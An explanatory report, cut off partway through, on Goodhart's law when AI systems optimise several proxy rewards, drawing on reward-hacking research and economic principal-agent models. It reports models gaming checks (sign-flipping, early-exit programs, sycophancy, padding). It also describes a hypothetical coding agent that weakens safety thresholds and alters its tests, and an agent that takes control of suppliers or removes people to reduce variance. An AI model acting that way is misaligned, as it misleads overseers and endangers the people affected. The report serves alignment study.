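# Goodhart's law with several objectives: how agents optimising multiple proxy measures go wrong, and what helps

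## What are measured objectives, and what can go wrong when there are several?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. The idea comes from economics, and artificial intelligence researchers now apply it to systems that learn by raising a numerical score. Discussions of the law mostly concern a single measure, but designers of AI systems often use several because no single number captures what they want. Training then optimises all of them together.

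Suppose the designer of a question-answering assistant wants its answers to help the people who ask. This is the true objective, but nobody can write it down in full, so the designer scores answers instead. An answer earns one point for correctness if its result matches an answer key, one point for brevity if it has fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and between zero and one point for approval, depending on how much users like it. Each score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for all or part of the true objective. Together, the three scores are the assistant's measured objectives.

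### From several scores to one number

The scores form a vector, such as (0, 1, 0.5) for an answer that is wrong, short and moderately popular. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the general case as a reward function that returns two or more numbers instead of one. Its examples include a reservoir whose operators care about electricity, irrigation and floods. A single number would rank any two plans for running the reservoir, but several numbers give only a partial ranking, because one plan may produce more electricity and another fewer floods.

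A partial ranking still rules out some options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, so switching from an option on the front to one that is better on one objective always means doing worse on another. The table gives invented average scores for four versions of the assistant.

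| Version | Correctness | Brevity | Approval | Plain sum | Sum with correctness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Terse | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Rambling | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The careful version dominates the rambling one. Careful, terse and flattering all lie on the front.

Standard training methods need a single number, so the designer must also choose an aggregation rule, a function that combines the scores into one. Hayes and colleagues call it a utility or scalarisation function. The usual choice is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃, where each r is a score and each w its weight. The terse assistant wins with equal weights, but the careful one wins on the same scores if correctness counts double. Hayes and colleagues complain that engineers often guess at a reward and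 adjust it until the resulting behaviour seems acceptable, so the engineers decide the trade-off instead of the people who ought to.

A sum also loses information. With equal weights, the vectors [1,0,0], [0,1,0] and [0,0,1] all add up to 1, so training on the sum treats them alike. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) interprets them, for mathematics problems, as a correct answer in the wrong format, a wrong answer in the right format, and an answer whose only merit is its length.

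Staying on the Pareto front is no safeguard either, because only the measured objectives define the front. The flattering assistant is on it but may still be the worst of the four for its users. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a trained model against a true reward not used in training, rather than treating Pareto optimality on the measured rewards as enough.

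### How training raises a reward

In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces several answers to a question, the aggregation rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This is repeated over many questions, and the procedure takes no account of why an answer scored well. The probability the model currently gives to each possible answer is called its policy. GRPO, a method used in several of the recent experiments, scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" to mean a search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward but may never reach the best one, and this report uses the word in the same way.

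A program can compare a result with an answer key and count tokens, but measuring approval requires people, who are too slow and expensive to rate every answer in a long training run. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people choose between pairs of answers and the network learns to assign higher numbers to the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that get higher numbers. The assistant's approval score is two steps away from what the designer wants, because the network's prediction stands in for what users like, which in turn stands in for what helps them. In a post from the period of its GPT-3 models, OpenAI acknowledged both gaps but set the second aside to study the first.

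### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, formulated the law in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody leans on it to control an outcome. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University illustrates this with a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Ring sales are correlated with marriages, and marriages with births, but couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so the correlation breaks down as soon as the government restricts sales. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more popular wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses audit at British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

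Goodhart's law predicts that as a system trains, the proxy and the true objective will rise together at first, and then the proxy will keep rising while the true objective falls. OpenAI saw this in its early work on summarisation, where the true objective typically began to fall after reinforcement learning had moved the model about 10 nats from its starting point (a nat is a unit for how far the distribution of answers has shifted). Wang and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, find the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then dropped in only 19.3% of their experiments. They had paired true rewards with imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, and gradually increased the optimisation.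 Their result suggests that the pattern is common but not universal, though the figure depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled and is not an estimate for language models.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that break the relation between a measure and its goal, and these often occur together. They analyse the case of one measure and say only that cases with several follow "similar dynamics", so the comments below on several measures extend their scheme.

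In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Choosing the answers with the highest scores therefore selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average has an expected quality only one point above average. When several measures are added together, their independent errors partly cancel, but any error they share remains.

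Extremal failures occur because very high scores fall outside the range where anyone checked the relation between the measure and the goal. For example, shorter answers may well be clearer among those of 100 to 500 tokens, but an eight-token answer has no room for an explanation. With several measures, an answer can have an ordinary score on each one and still have a combination of scores that nobody had seen when choosing the measures.

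In the causal variant, an intervention changes the relation between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with two measures. Students' results on two tests correlate, but if a teacher drills general test-taking skills, the remaining correlation is probably weaker because it now rests on other factors. Agreement between several measures is therefore poor evidence that they will still agree after training has acted on something they share.

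In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. When there are several measures, such an agent can put its effort into whichever is easiest to fake. Regressional, extremal and causal failures don't require such an agent, so they can arise in training an assistant whether or not the assistant has goals.

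### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the possibility of failure a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under the proxy and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Suppose the careful assistant in the table helps people more than the terse one. The proxy, here the plain sum, ranks the terse assistant higher, 2.0 to 1.9. The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair because they rank the two policies in opposite order.

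Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that choose at random between actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in trivial cases, where both rank all policies alike or one of them rates every policy the same. Almost any imperfect proxy is therefore hackable in this sense. This means that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to such a change.

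Reward hacking is a gain in the proxy reward that comes with a loss in the true objective. Definitions differ on the baseline for measuring that loss. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy under which the proxy and true rewards correlate, and counts a result as hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. An assistant that improves a great deal on the true reward and then loses half of that improvement has passed through a hackable pair of policies, but it has not hacked its reward by this later definition. The stricter threshold makes practical sense because a designer whose trained model does worse than the base policy would have done better not to train it.

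### Omission, neglect and gaming

With several measures, the true objective can suffer in ways that call for different repairs.

Omission means sacrificing a value that no measure covers. Suppose a user asks the assistant how much of a painkiller to take. The answer key contains the dose and no score covers warnings, so a sentence about not drinking alcohol with the tablets earns nothing for correctness and may lose the point for brevity. Training can remove such sentences while all three scores go up. Leaving something out is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.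 For richer settings, they cite a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that under certain assumptions, leaving out relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

Neglect is stranger, because training abandons an objective that the designer did measure and reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on correctness plus a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens, the same rule as in the example. They show its answers to one problem, which asks for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4, while the model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

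Yuan and colleagues recorded the same pattern over a training run with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, which makes it less likely that the single problem was an accident. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, so anyone watching only the total would have thought training was going well. Format and length together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

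Gaming raises a measure without raising what it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues report that human raters often find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness, and that models trained on such ratings pad their text with repetition, formatting and empty phrases. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, in which case training produces models that agree with users even when the users are wrong. Both padding and agreement can raise the assistant's approval score. The brevity score discourages padding but not agreement, which needs no extra tokens. Checking against the answer key detects mistaken agreement only on questions that have a key.

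The line between neglect and gaming depends on what a score is for. If the brevity score is only meant to keep answers short, the eight-token reply succeeds on brevity and neglects correctness. If the designer meant the score to measure conciseness, saying what is needed in few words, the reply also games it. Li and colleagues describe most of their failed runs as gaming. One model flipped the sign of its final answer to pass a check on the sign, and others wrote programs that exited at once to collect a reward for speed. Both descriptions can be true of the same run. Someone monitoring training can detect neglect in the separate scores, but not in the total. Omission and gaming can occur even when every score is good, and then the only way to find them is to examine the answers.

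### Why more measures look like the cure

Designers can respond to the missing warnings by adding a score for warnings, and to the flattery by adding a check on facts. A trick that raises one measure may lower another, as padding lowers the brevity score, so a larger set of measures should leave fewer tricks that work.

There is some evidence for this from image generation. A model trained only on a reward that software can verify, such as whether the requested objects appear in the picture, tends to drop or simplify the background and to repeat structures that the reward favours. Combining *GenEval*, a reward of this kind, with a second reward that predicts human preferences kept the requested objects in the pictures and made the scenes richer, according to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026). The second reward delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but with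 long enough training the shortcuts could still take over.

However, the model trained on correctness alone solved the remainder problem, while the model also trained with a perfectly accurate brevity reward did not. Each new measure adds a proxy that the model can learn to game and an objective that training can improve at the expense of another. Neglect can occur only when there are at least two objectives. Whether an additional measure does more good than harm therefore has to be established case by case.

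## What happens to values that none of the measures covers?

In the painkiller example, training can remove the warning about alcohol because no score covers it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of a problem's variables, he wrote, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

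The values become extreme because nothing in the objective penalises moving them further. If shortening the warnings raises the score a little, removing them raises it more. Russell says this happens "often", but doesn't say when, or how much harm it does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answered both questions for a simple mathematical model.

### A model of omission

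The model has a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The human values L attributes of the world, and the list s = (s₁, …, s_L) gives the amount of each. True utility U(s) is a number that represents the human's true objective, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. The human cannot write down all L attributes, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J < L. The rest are "unmentioned" attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the proxy forever if there is no maximum.

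Omitting attributes from the measures does harm in this model because resources are limited. The limit is G(s) ≤ 0, where G, like U, increases with every attribute. Once the robot reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's J measures have no error, so the model contains no gaming and any harm comes only from omission.

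Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leaves out diversity and well-being.

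By Theorem 1, if optimisation converges to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. For example, if diversity were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase revenue and obtain a higher proxy score, so optimisation would not have ended. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is not always bad for the human, because a state with some attributes at their floors may still be a good one.

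Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. If, for every level of true utility u, the set of possible worlds at least as good as u is compact, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that the minimum value of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. This holds whichever J attributes the designer picks and however the robot optimises them. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can push as far as possible while repeatedly returning to worlds at least as good as u.

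A compact set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. The condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It fails if attributes can replace each other indefinitely. Suppose true utility is the sum of the attributes and the resource limit also applies to that sum. One more unit of revenue then makes up for one lost unit of diversity no matter how little diversity remains, so the robot can keep reducing diversity forever without making the human worse off. The condition typically holds when trading diversity for revenue gets steadily worse, either because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before or because it uses more resources.

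### Four attributes competing for space

Call the recommendation system's attributes A (revenue), B (engagement quality), C (diversity) and D (well-being), and let true utility be A + B + C + D. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the resource limit A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 and plot true utility rising, levelling off and then falling as the robot optimises its proxy. This limit breaks their assumption that lowering an attribute frees resources, because lowering diversity from −1 to −2 raises C² from 1 to 4. Under this limit, the proxy A + B is highest at A = B = 7.07 and C = D = 0, even if the attributes' minimum values are far below zero. True utility there is 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20. A platform that started above 14.1 loses utility, but the loss is bounded, so the example does not illustrate Theorem 2.

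An exponential limit, e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D ≤ 4, does satisfy the assumptions. Here e^A represents the space on the page given to attribute A, out of four units in total. An attribute's value is the natural logarithm of its space, so one unit is worth 0, half a unit −0.69 and a tenth of a unit −2.30. Doubling an attribute's space always adds the same amount of value, so a given amount of extra space adds the most value to the attribute that has the least space.

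Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility from spending slightly more of the resource on it. Formally, it is ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂G/∂sᵢ, which here equals one divided by the attribute's units of space. The table shows a robot that optimises A + B.

| Units each for A and B | Units each for C and D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D |
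|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.39 | −0.58 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.28 | −3.32 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 1.38 | −7.83 | 0.50 | 100 |

The page starts with too little space for revenue and engagement, so moving space to them raises both the proxy and true utility until all four attributes have one unit each. After that, the robot keeps taking space from the other two attributes, where it adds more to true utility. The final step in the table raises the proxy by less than 0.1 and lowers true utility by 4.5.

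The compactness condition is easy to check here. When one attribute has almost no space, the other three can add up to at most 3 ln(4/3), or 0.86. So a page with a true utility of −3 or better cannot have any attribute below −3.86, and the same reasoning works for any other utility level.

Adding a third measure reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If the proxy is A + B + C and only well-being (D) is missing, the robot leaves D with 0.1 units and divides the rest equally, for a true utility of −1.52, compared with −3.32 under two measures. If it leaves D with only 0.01 units, true utility is −3.75, compared with −7.83. Covering one of the two missing values roughly halves the loss here, but the loss still grows without limit as the floor for the other approaches zero.

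### When the weights are wrong

A designer may also include an attribute in the proxy but give it the wrong weight. With logarithmic values, the resulting loss of true utility has an exact formula. Let fᵢ be the share of the resource that goes to attribute i, wᵢ the attribute's true weight and vᵢ its weight in the proxy, with each set of numbers summing to 1. Apart from a constant that depends on the total amount of the resource, true utility is Σ wᵢ ln fᵢ and the proxy is Σ vᵢ ln fᵢ.

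At the proxy's maximum, a little extra resource must add equally to the proxy wherever the robot spends it, since otherwise the robot could gain by moving some. The gain from attribute i is vᵢ/fᵢ, and the only shares that make this ratio equal for all attributes and sum to 1 are fᵢ = vᵢ. The robot therefore spends in proportion to the proxy's weights, whereas the best shares for the human are fᵢ = wᵢ. The difference in true utility is

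loss = Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ − Σ wᵢ ln vᵢ = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the weights are right and positive otherwise.

If the true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the proxy weights are (0.6, 0.39, 0.01), the three terms are −0.09, −0.08 and 0.60. The loss is about 0.43, which hurts the human as much as losing 35% of the whole resource. All of it comes from the third attribute, which the designer almost left out. Reversing each error gives proxy weights of (0.4, 0.21, 0.39) and a loss of only about 0.085, equivalent to losing 8% of the resource. Giving an attribute too little weight can therefore be far worse than giving it too much by the same amount.

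Small errors in the weights cause little loss: weights of (0.52, 0.29, 0.19) lose less than 0.001. But reducing the third weight from 0.01 to 0.001, and adding the difference to the second, raises the loss from 0.43 to 0.88, and the loss grows without bound as the third weight approaches zero. A weight of exactly zero omits the attribute, which is the case Theorem 2 covers. If values behave at all like this, designers should worry more about attributes with a weight close to zero than about fine-tuning the weights.

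### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot with an incomplete proxy can still benefit the human if the designer changes the set-up, for example by making the robot hold every attribute the proxy omits at its current value. If the proxy gives the measured attributes the same value as the human does, any rise in the proxy then raises true utility by the same amount.

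This is safe, but it can prevent good changes as well as bad ones. In the first row of the table, diversity and well-being have three units of space between them, and revenue and engagement already divide the fourth equally. A robot that may not change diversity or well-being can do nothing useful there, even though moving some of their space to revenue and engagement would raise true utility by 0.58. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to hold fixed. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by limiting how much a robot changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult to do reliably.

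The human can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time observing the state of the world and either rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity or switching the robot off. In the first row of the table those attributes are A and B, so A + B is the right proxy for now. Once all four sensitivities reach 1, the human should switch the robot off. If the robot has already reached the third row, the human can reward C + D to make it move the space back.

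According to Theorem 3, an increase in a proxy chosen in this way also increases true utility, but only near the current state. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough to stay near that state until the next revision. It must also be "efficient", meaning roughly that it changes no attribute more than its gain on the proxy requires. Without efficiency, the proof fails. The robot could destroy a large amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before the first revision, and its proxy would still improve. The human could guarantee no loss from such a robot only by switching it off at once, which would also prevent any gain.

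An efficient robot avoids pointless destruction, but it may still make harmful exchanges, such as lowering diversity to make room for revenue. Training does not guarantee that a language model will avoid even pointless destruction. If removing a warning does not affect the reward, an update that raises the reward for some other reason can also remove the warning. Revising the proxy also depends on the human knowing how sensitive the unmentioned attributes are, and in the recommendation example these include community well-being, the hardest attribute to measure. A rough judgement of which attributes matter most at the moment may be enough, and this is easier than building a measure that can withstand optimisation. But the human will not revise the proxy in response to a decline that nobody notices. The robot must also leave the human free to make revisions.

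Revising the proxy may also fail to reach the best state. Suppose A, B and C have 0.8 units of space each, D has 1.6, and the proxy can include at most two attributes. The human's utility is then equally sensitive to A, B and C. A robot rewarded for A + B could take space from C, where it is worth just as much to the human, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

Combining the two remedies solves this problem. The human rewards the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds all the others fixed. In the example, the robot first optimises A + D and gives them 1.2 units each, which raises true utility from −0.20 to −0.08. Optimising B + A then gives B and A one unit each, and optimising C + D does the same for C and D, which brings true utility to its maximum of 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state in general, as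 long as each further unit of an attribute adds no more utility, and takes no fewer resources, than the one before. The procedure has the practical difficulties of both remedies, because the robot must be able to keep unlisted attributes fixed and the human must know which attributes are the most and least sensitive.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorems apply only if lowering an unmentioned attribute frees something that the robot can use. For the question-answering assistant, that depends on the length of the answer. Under the 200-token limit for brevity, adding a 20-token warning to a 120-token answer doesn't change the score, but adding it to a 190-token answer loses the whole brevity point. The assistant is therefore under pressure to omit warnings from longer answers.

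Some values also rise together. A correct dose protects the person who takes the painkiller, so training on correctness improves safety even though no score measures safety. The model excludes such cases because, in it, lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not estimate how often real attributes compete, and the frequency surely varies from task to task. Competition probably becomes more common as optimisation gets stronger, because a robot that has used up every easy improvement can make progress only by making something else worse. Values that rise together under ordinary conditions may also stop doing so under extreme ones, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

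The size of the loss depends on how low the uncovered values can fall. In the four-attribute example, if diversity and well-being cannot fall below half a unit of space each, the robot's final state has a true utility of −0.58, the same as at the start. With floors of 0.8 units, it ends at −0.08, and the human is better off than before despite the incomplete proxy. Many real attributes have a floor, either because they cannot fall below zero, like the number of warnings, or because a law or product rule requires a minimum. But a floor does not guarantee a tolerable result, since one missing warning can lead to a death. When designers cannot cover everything, they should begin with the values whose lowest possible level would be disastrous.

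The robot in the model also pushes its proxy as high as it can. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, asks whether Russell's remark still holds for an agent with an ordinary target. It imagines an AI system that builds widgets. A reward that grows with every widget favours taking over the world to build more of them, but a target of 15 widgets seems to require no more than an efficient factory. If v is the number of widgets and the reward is −(v − 15)², however, the expected reward equals

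−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

An agent whose average output is exactly 15 can still score higher by reducing the variance, for instance by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. These actions can push variables outside the objective to extremes, just as maximising the number of widgets would. This applies only to an agent that has such options, so it matters more for a system that runs a company than for one that writes short answers.

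### An argument without a shared resource

More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* without assuming that attributes compete for anything. They study a capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes instead of actions. In one of their hypothetical cases, an electricity company trains a coding agent on two measures, the number of outages and whether the software passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both scores look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random could hardly get a software change accepted, so the danger in this case comes from the agent's competence.

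Marklund and colleagues then ask how much information about the true objective the designer must put into the proxy to avoid catastrophe, meaning a result below some safety threshold. They prove that the designer needs at least D/p bits. The term p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p accounts for the many alternatives the designer must provide because most of the good outcomes turn out to be unattainable.

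They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, which would be infeasible. But the bound can also be modest. Suppose that, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, the safety threshold is 0.5, the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective is 0.01 (including an allowance for its variability), and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which a developer could supply. The much larger figures require good outcomes to be far rarer than one in a billion.

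The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In a second version, Marklund and colleagues let the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would probably still be prohibitive. In practice, much depends on how well reward models generalise to outcomes unlike any in their training data.

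The bound applies to an objective that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if the designer keeps updating the objective while the agent acts, but they do not establish when updating would prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a similar kind of revision.

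## What does economics show about workers with several measured tasks?

Employers faced the problem of several objectives long before AI designers did. A school wants its teachers to teach basic skills and encourage curiosity, but standardised tests cover only the basic skills. Supporters of paying teachers by test results argued that teachers would work harder. Critics replied that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, and that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a mathematical model in which the critics can be right.

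It is a principal-agent model, in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort the employer cannot see directly. Tasks compete for the worker's effort, as attributes of the world compete for a shared resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omission. The employer decides how strongly to reward each measure.

### Effort, pay and risk

The worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, t₁, t₂ and so on. This effort is worth B(t) to the employer and places a burden C(t) on the worker in fatigue and lost time. The employer sees only noisy measures of the effort. In the simplest case, the wage is a fixed sum plus α per unit of one measure.

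Noise makes the wage uncertain, and a risk-averse worker would accept lower average pay to avoid the uncertainty. In the model this reduction is ½rσ²α², where r is the worker's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best rate for employer and worker together maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½rσ²α².

The fixed part of the wage only divides this total between them.

When a worker has only one task, a higher rate of pay for measured output brings more effort but also exposes the worker to more risk, so the employer must balance the two. Economists had studied this trade-off for years, but it did not explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to workers usually having other tasks as well.

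### A task that the employer cannot measure

Suppose the school can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) but not the encouragement of curiosity (task 2). The teacher chooses her efforts to maximise αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). She works on basic skills until one more unit of effort costs her as much as it pays. She works on curiosity until one more unit would start to cost her something, since it pays nothing. In symbols,

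C₁ = α and C₂ = 0.

A single subscript gives the rate at which cost or value rises with effort on that task, and a double subscript gives how fast that rate changes. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes work on the other more tiring.

If the school raises α slightly, the teacher does more for basic skills. To keep C₂ at zero, she must also change her effort on curiosity by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for each extra unit on basic skills. Putting this into the condition C₁ = α shows that each unit of α adds 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) units of effort on basic skills. An extra unit is worth B₁ to the school directly, but it displaces curiosity worth B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, and it costs the teacher α. At the best rate, the net gain from raising α equals the added cost of risk:

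(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = rσ₁²α.

Solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula,

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Let B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ₁² all equal 1. If the tasks do not compete (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate is 0.5. If C₁₂ = 0.5, it falls to 0.29, even though the test measures basic skills as well as before. If curiosity is also worth twice as much as basic skills, the best rate is zero, and if curiosity is worth more than that, the best rate is negative. If the tasks instead help each other (C₁₂ = −0.5), with the other values all equal to 1 again, the best rate rises to 0.86.

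The formula applies only if the teacher would put some effort into encouraging curiosity on a fixed salary, because otherwise a bonus would have no unpaid effort to displace. Single-task models usually assume that nobody works without incentive pay, which makes no difference to the result when there is only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that people enjoy work up to a point.

To illustrate the loss, suppose the teacher's cost function is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 1.5(t₁ + t₂), where the last term is the teacher's enjoyment, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the school. The table shows the combined gains to the school and teacher, compared with a fixed salary.

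| Rate α | Effort on basic skills | Effort on curiosity | Gain if risk doesn't matter | Gain if rσ₁² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.50 |

At a rate of 1, the teacher receives the full value of what she adds to basic skills. That rate would be ideal if she had no other task and didn't mind risk. Because she does have another task, it cancels the whole gain even when risk doesn't matter. Her effort on basic skills has more than doubled, so a school that looked only at test results would probably call the scheme a success.

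### Equal compensation

The conflict is sharpest when how tiring the work is depends only on the worker's total effort, t₁ + t₂. She then puts all her effort into whichever task pays more for the next unit. An employer who wants effort on both tasks must therefore pay the same for an extra unit of effort on each. Economists call this the equal-compensation principle. If extra effort on one task earns nothing because nobody can measure it, extra effort on the other must earn nothing too.

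Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed, however small, then moves all the contractor's attention to speed. On a fixed fee, the contractor still works as long as work is not unpleasant, and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is therefore best, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

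They use this to explain why bonuses for timely completion are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners change their plans so often that a bonus clause would lapse.

The principle also applies to tasks the employer measures. If two tasks are perfect substitutes and a unit of effort earns more on one than on the other, the worker abandons the one that pays less, which is neglect rather than omission. AI training has a counterpart, in which easy rewards crowd out hard ones. In the table above, the tasks are only partial substitutes, so a moderate bonus does some good, and the teacher stops teaching curiosity entirely only when the rate reaches 1.5.

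Besides changing the rate, an employer can restrict the competing activity, for instance by forbidding staff to do personal business in working hours, or split the work between jobs. In another version of their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the firm should put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the remaining tasks into another with weak ones. A school could pay one teacher by results for basic skills and give another a fixed salary for everything else, provided the subjects can be taught separately.

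Ownership can also discourage people from sacrificing a business's long-term value for immediate sales. At the time of the paper, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, so their income depended heavily on what they sold, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no performance pay. Franchisees also owned their restaurants' future value, which gave them a reason to protect it. This pattern fits the model, but it is a weak test because firms choose between franchising and ownership for many reasons.

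### Distortion is different from noise

A precise measure can still misdirect workers' effort. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures with two parameters, risk, which comes from noise, and distortion, which is a mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the value to the employer.

The difference is easiest to see when tasks do not compete. Suppose each unit of effort tᵢ on task i adds bᵢ to the employer's value and mᵢ to the measure, and effort costs the worker ½(t₁² + t₂² + …). If the employer pays α per unit of the measure, the worker chooses tᵢ = αmᵢ. Changing α therefore changes the amount of effort but not the proportions in which the worker divides it among tasks. With no cost of risk, the best rate achieves a share cos²θ of the greatest possible gain, where θ is the angle between the vectors b and m.

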